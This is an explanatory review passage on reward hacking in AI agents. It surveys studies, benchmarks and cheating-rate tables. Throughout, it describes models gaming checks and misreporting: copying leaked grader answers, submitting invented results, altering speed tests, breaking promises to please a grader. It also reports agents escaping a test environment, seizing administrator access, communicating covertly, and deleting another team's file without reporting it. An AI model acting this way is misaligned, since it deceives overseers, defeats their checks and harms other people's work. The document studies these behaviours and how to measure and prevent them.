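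*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better, perhaps because cheating then broke no rule.

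The effect seems to depend on the conditions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and found such misbehaviour only at low rates. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat later misbehaved more seriously.

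### Siding with the grader

A model can pursue a grader's approval without tampering with the grader. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues high grades behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Cohen's camera and box example poses the same problem. In both cases, the solution is to create a situation where the two explanations predict different results.

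In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task and defined *reward-seeking* as the degree to which the model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

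Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's model o3 at two stages of its training, both before any safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
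| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, although the strength of the trend varied by test. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

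Højmark and colleagues put the preference in documents rather than in the prompt, where a model might recognize it as part of a test. In one case where the prompt did state the preference, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and did what the user asked. By contrast, a late version of o3 gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one and data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even numbers.

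These results bear on the dispute about whether training produces agents that care about reward. They show that training can produce a model whose choices depend on its beliefs about the grader, and that more training can strengthen that dependence. But the o3 versions were intermediate and had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that people used. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. And in the promise test, the model gave the grader what it supposedly wanted, but the test did not involve taking control of the grader, which Cohen's argument predicts.

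### When honest work is hard

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on office-like computing tasks that they could also do honestly. In one example, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found a folder meant for the grading program, copied the answers from it and finished in two steps instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a small prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the model, and handed in invented results and an empty file.

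The share of runs with such a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering was one of six kinds of cheating that Thaman counted. The most common were skipping required steps, at 31 percent of cases, and using leaked answers, at 24 percent, but tampering was prominent for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a typical case, the agent changed the number of repetitions in a speed test so that a program appeared to have sped up.

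DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs. It has the same base model as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples instead of by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in cheating.

All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from zero to 1.8 percent, which is too small a change to be significant on its own, and o3's rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. This pattern agrees with the earlier calculation that an agent has more to gain from tampering when honest work earns it less. Cheating also rose sharply in task chains long enough to include a step whose result the agent could not check. Without a way to check its work, an agent can't tell whether more honest effort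 will be worthwhile.

Making cheating harder should help for the same reason. Thaman protected the grading files, hid the leaked data and checked each step, which lowered the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models still completed about 83 percent of the tasks, so they had not needed the shortcuts.

Instructions are a weaker defence. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models hacking exercises and found cheating in 33.0 percent of runs. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, which is closer to tampering.

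An agent may learn a cheat from another agent rather than discover it for itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had agents share a record of their work and told them that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted and 34 percent among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject one.

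This weakens the earlier objection that an agent may never learn to tamper because it never tries, since one agent's discovery may be enough for a whole group that shares its work. However, Vaid's agents copied cheats on tests, which the instruction about passing tests may have seemed to permit. The same rates may not apply to an attack on the reward program.

### Satisfied without doing the task

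In most of these cases, cheating paid. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes agents that tampered although finishing the task would have earned them more. They played a grid game in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal brings a reward of up to 1. The agent also has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things, which grow over time and fall when it does something relevant. Its drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and at each step it earns the amount by which the drive has fallen:

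$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to $D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}}$, because all the terms in between cancel. Each need starts at 0.5, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. Designers might hope that such a low limit would make the reward safe from tampering.

Metoyer then gave the agents a button that sets all three needs to zero. The first press, made at the start, earns 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, pressing again ten steps later earns only about 0.012, which offsets what the growing needs have subtracted since the first press. The best plan is to press once or twice and then head for the goal. On 200 sampled maps, Metoyer found that such a plan always earned at least 1.46.

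Agents trained by PPO learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the button kept their needs low, earned about 0.7 in total and rarely opened the door.

The agents with a button failed to learn the task, and their behavior doesn't show addiction to the button. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than a purely random agent would. One likely reason they didn't learn is that a need already at zero can't be relieved, so picking up the key or opening the door no longer brought much reward. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs, trained on the task reward alone, learned the first game in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with needs and a button under comparable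 conditions.

A price on each press solved the problem:

| Price per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough. The experiment shows that even if designers prove that the best policy does the task, tampering can still cause harm. The earlier proofs and diagrams describe what an agent could gain, but a real learner may get stuck well short of that. Penalizing presses also requires the designers to know what counts as a press, which is easy with one button but hard with a computer network.

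### Current cheating rates

The models tested by Thaman and by Çağatan and Zhao are no longer the strongest. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer ones. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated at an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA lists some of these rates.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
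|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts tampering with the scorer together with other misconduct, such as crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra's low combined rate means it was caught tampering in at most 0.8 percent of these runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate could include many cases of tampering or hardly any.

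Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, but its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of the programming test MirrorCode, according to a finding by the evaluation group METR that Rogero cites. The UK AI Security Institute counts any step outside a task's permitted scope as cheating and warns that its monitoring program may miss some cases. Its figures for cheating in hacking exercises range from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but concludes that their cheating is more sophisticated.

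Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning sign for more important ones. Anthropic's experiments give this some support, since models in them went from small cheats to larger ones, but the contrary results suggest that this escalation doesn't always happen. Measuring how often a model would seize control of its reward requires giving it the opportunity and counting those attempts separately.

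In the most serious recent incident, which Rogero recounts, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. For more than two months before that, models in training had exploited an internal software system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It removed the models' access and continued training them, but within days they had found another way to communicate. The models acquired access and got it back after losing it, which resembles the securing behaviour in Cohen's argument. But they seem to have used it to get answers and coordinate, and nothing in Rogero's account suggests they were trying to guard a reward signal against people.

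### Acting without checking first

There is less evidence on irreversible actions, because most of these tests record whether an agent broke a rule, not whether it checked before acting. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario that comes close to testing this, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

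An agent deciding whether to delete a file faces the same choice as the rover. Finding out whether anyone needs the file usually takes little effort, and deletion may be irreversible, so the agent should check first unless it is almost certain that the file is unused. It might skip the check because it is overconfident, or because its objective is to free space, with no penalty for losing other teams' files. Better-calibrated estimates would help in the first case, as they did in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, but not in the second.

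In Sokoban, one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the hidden score subtracts points for pushes it can't undo. All four models scored between 6 and 10 points lower on the hidden score than on the observed reward. They could see the whole map before moving, so a lack of information was not the problem. Nobody had told them to keep the box movable, and the observed reward gave them no reason to.

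Reports from ordinary use are more numerous but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. It labelled 622 as destructive actions and 45 as tampering with tests, and rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that stopped to ask, and the collection leaves out tasks that went well, so these figures don't measure how often agents act without checking. They suggest that users notice destructive mistakes far more often than tampering.
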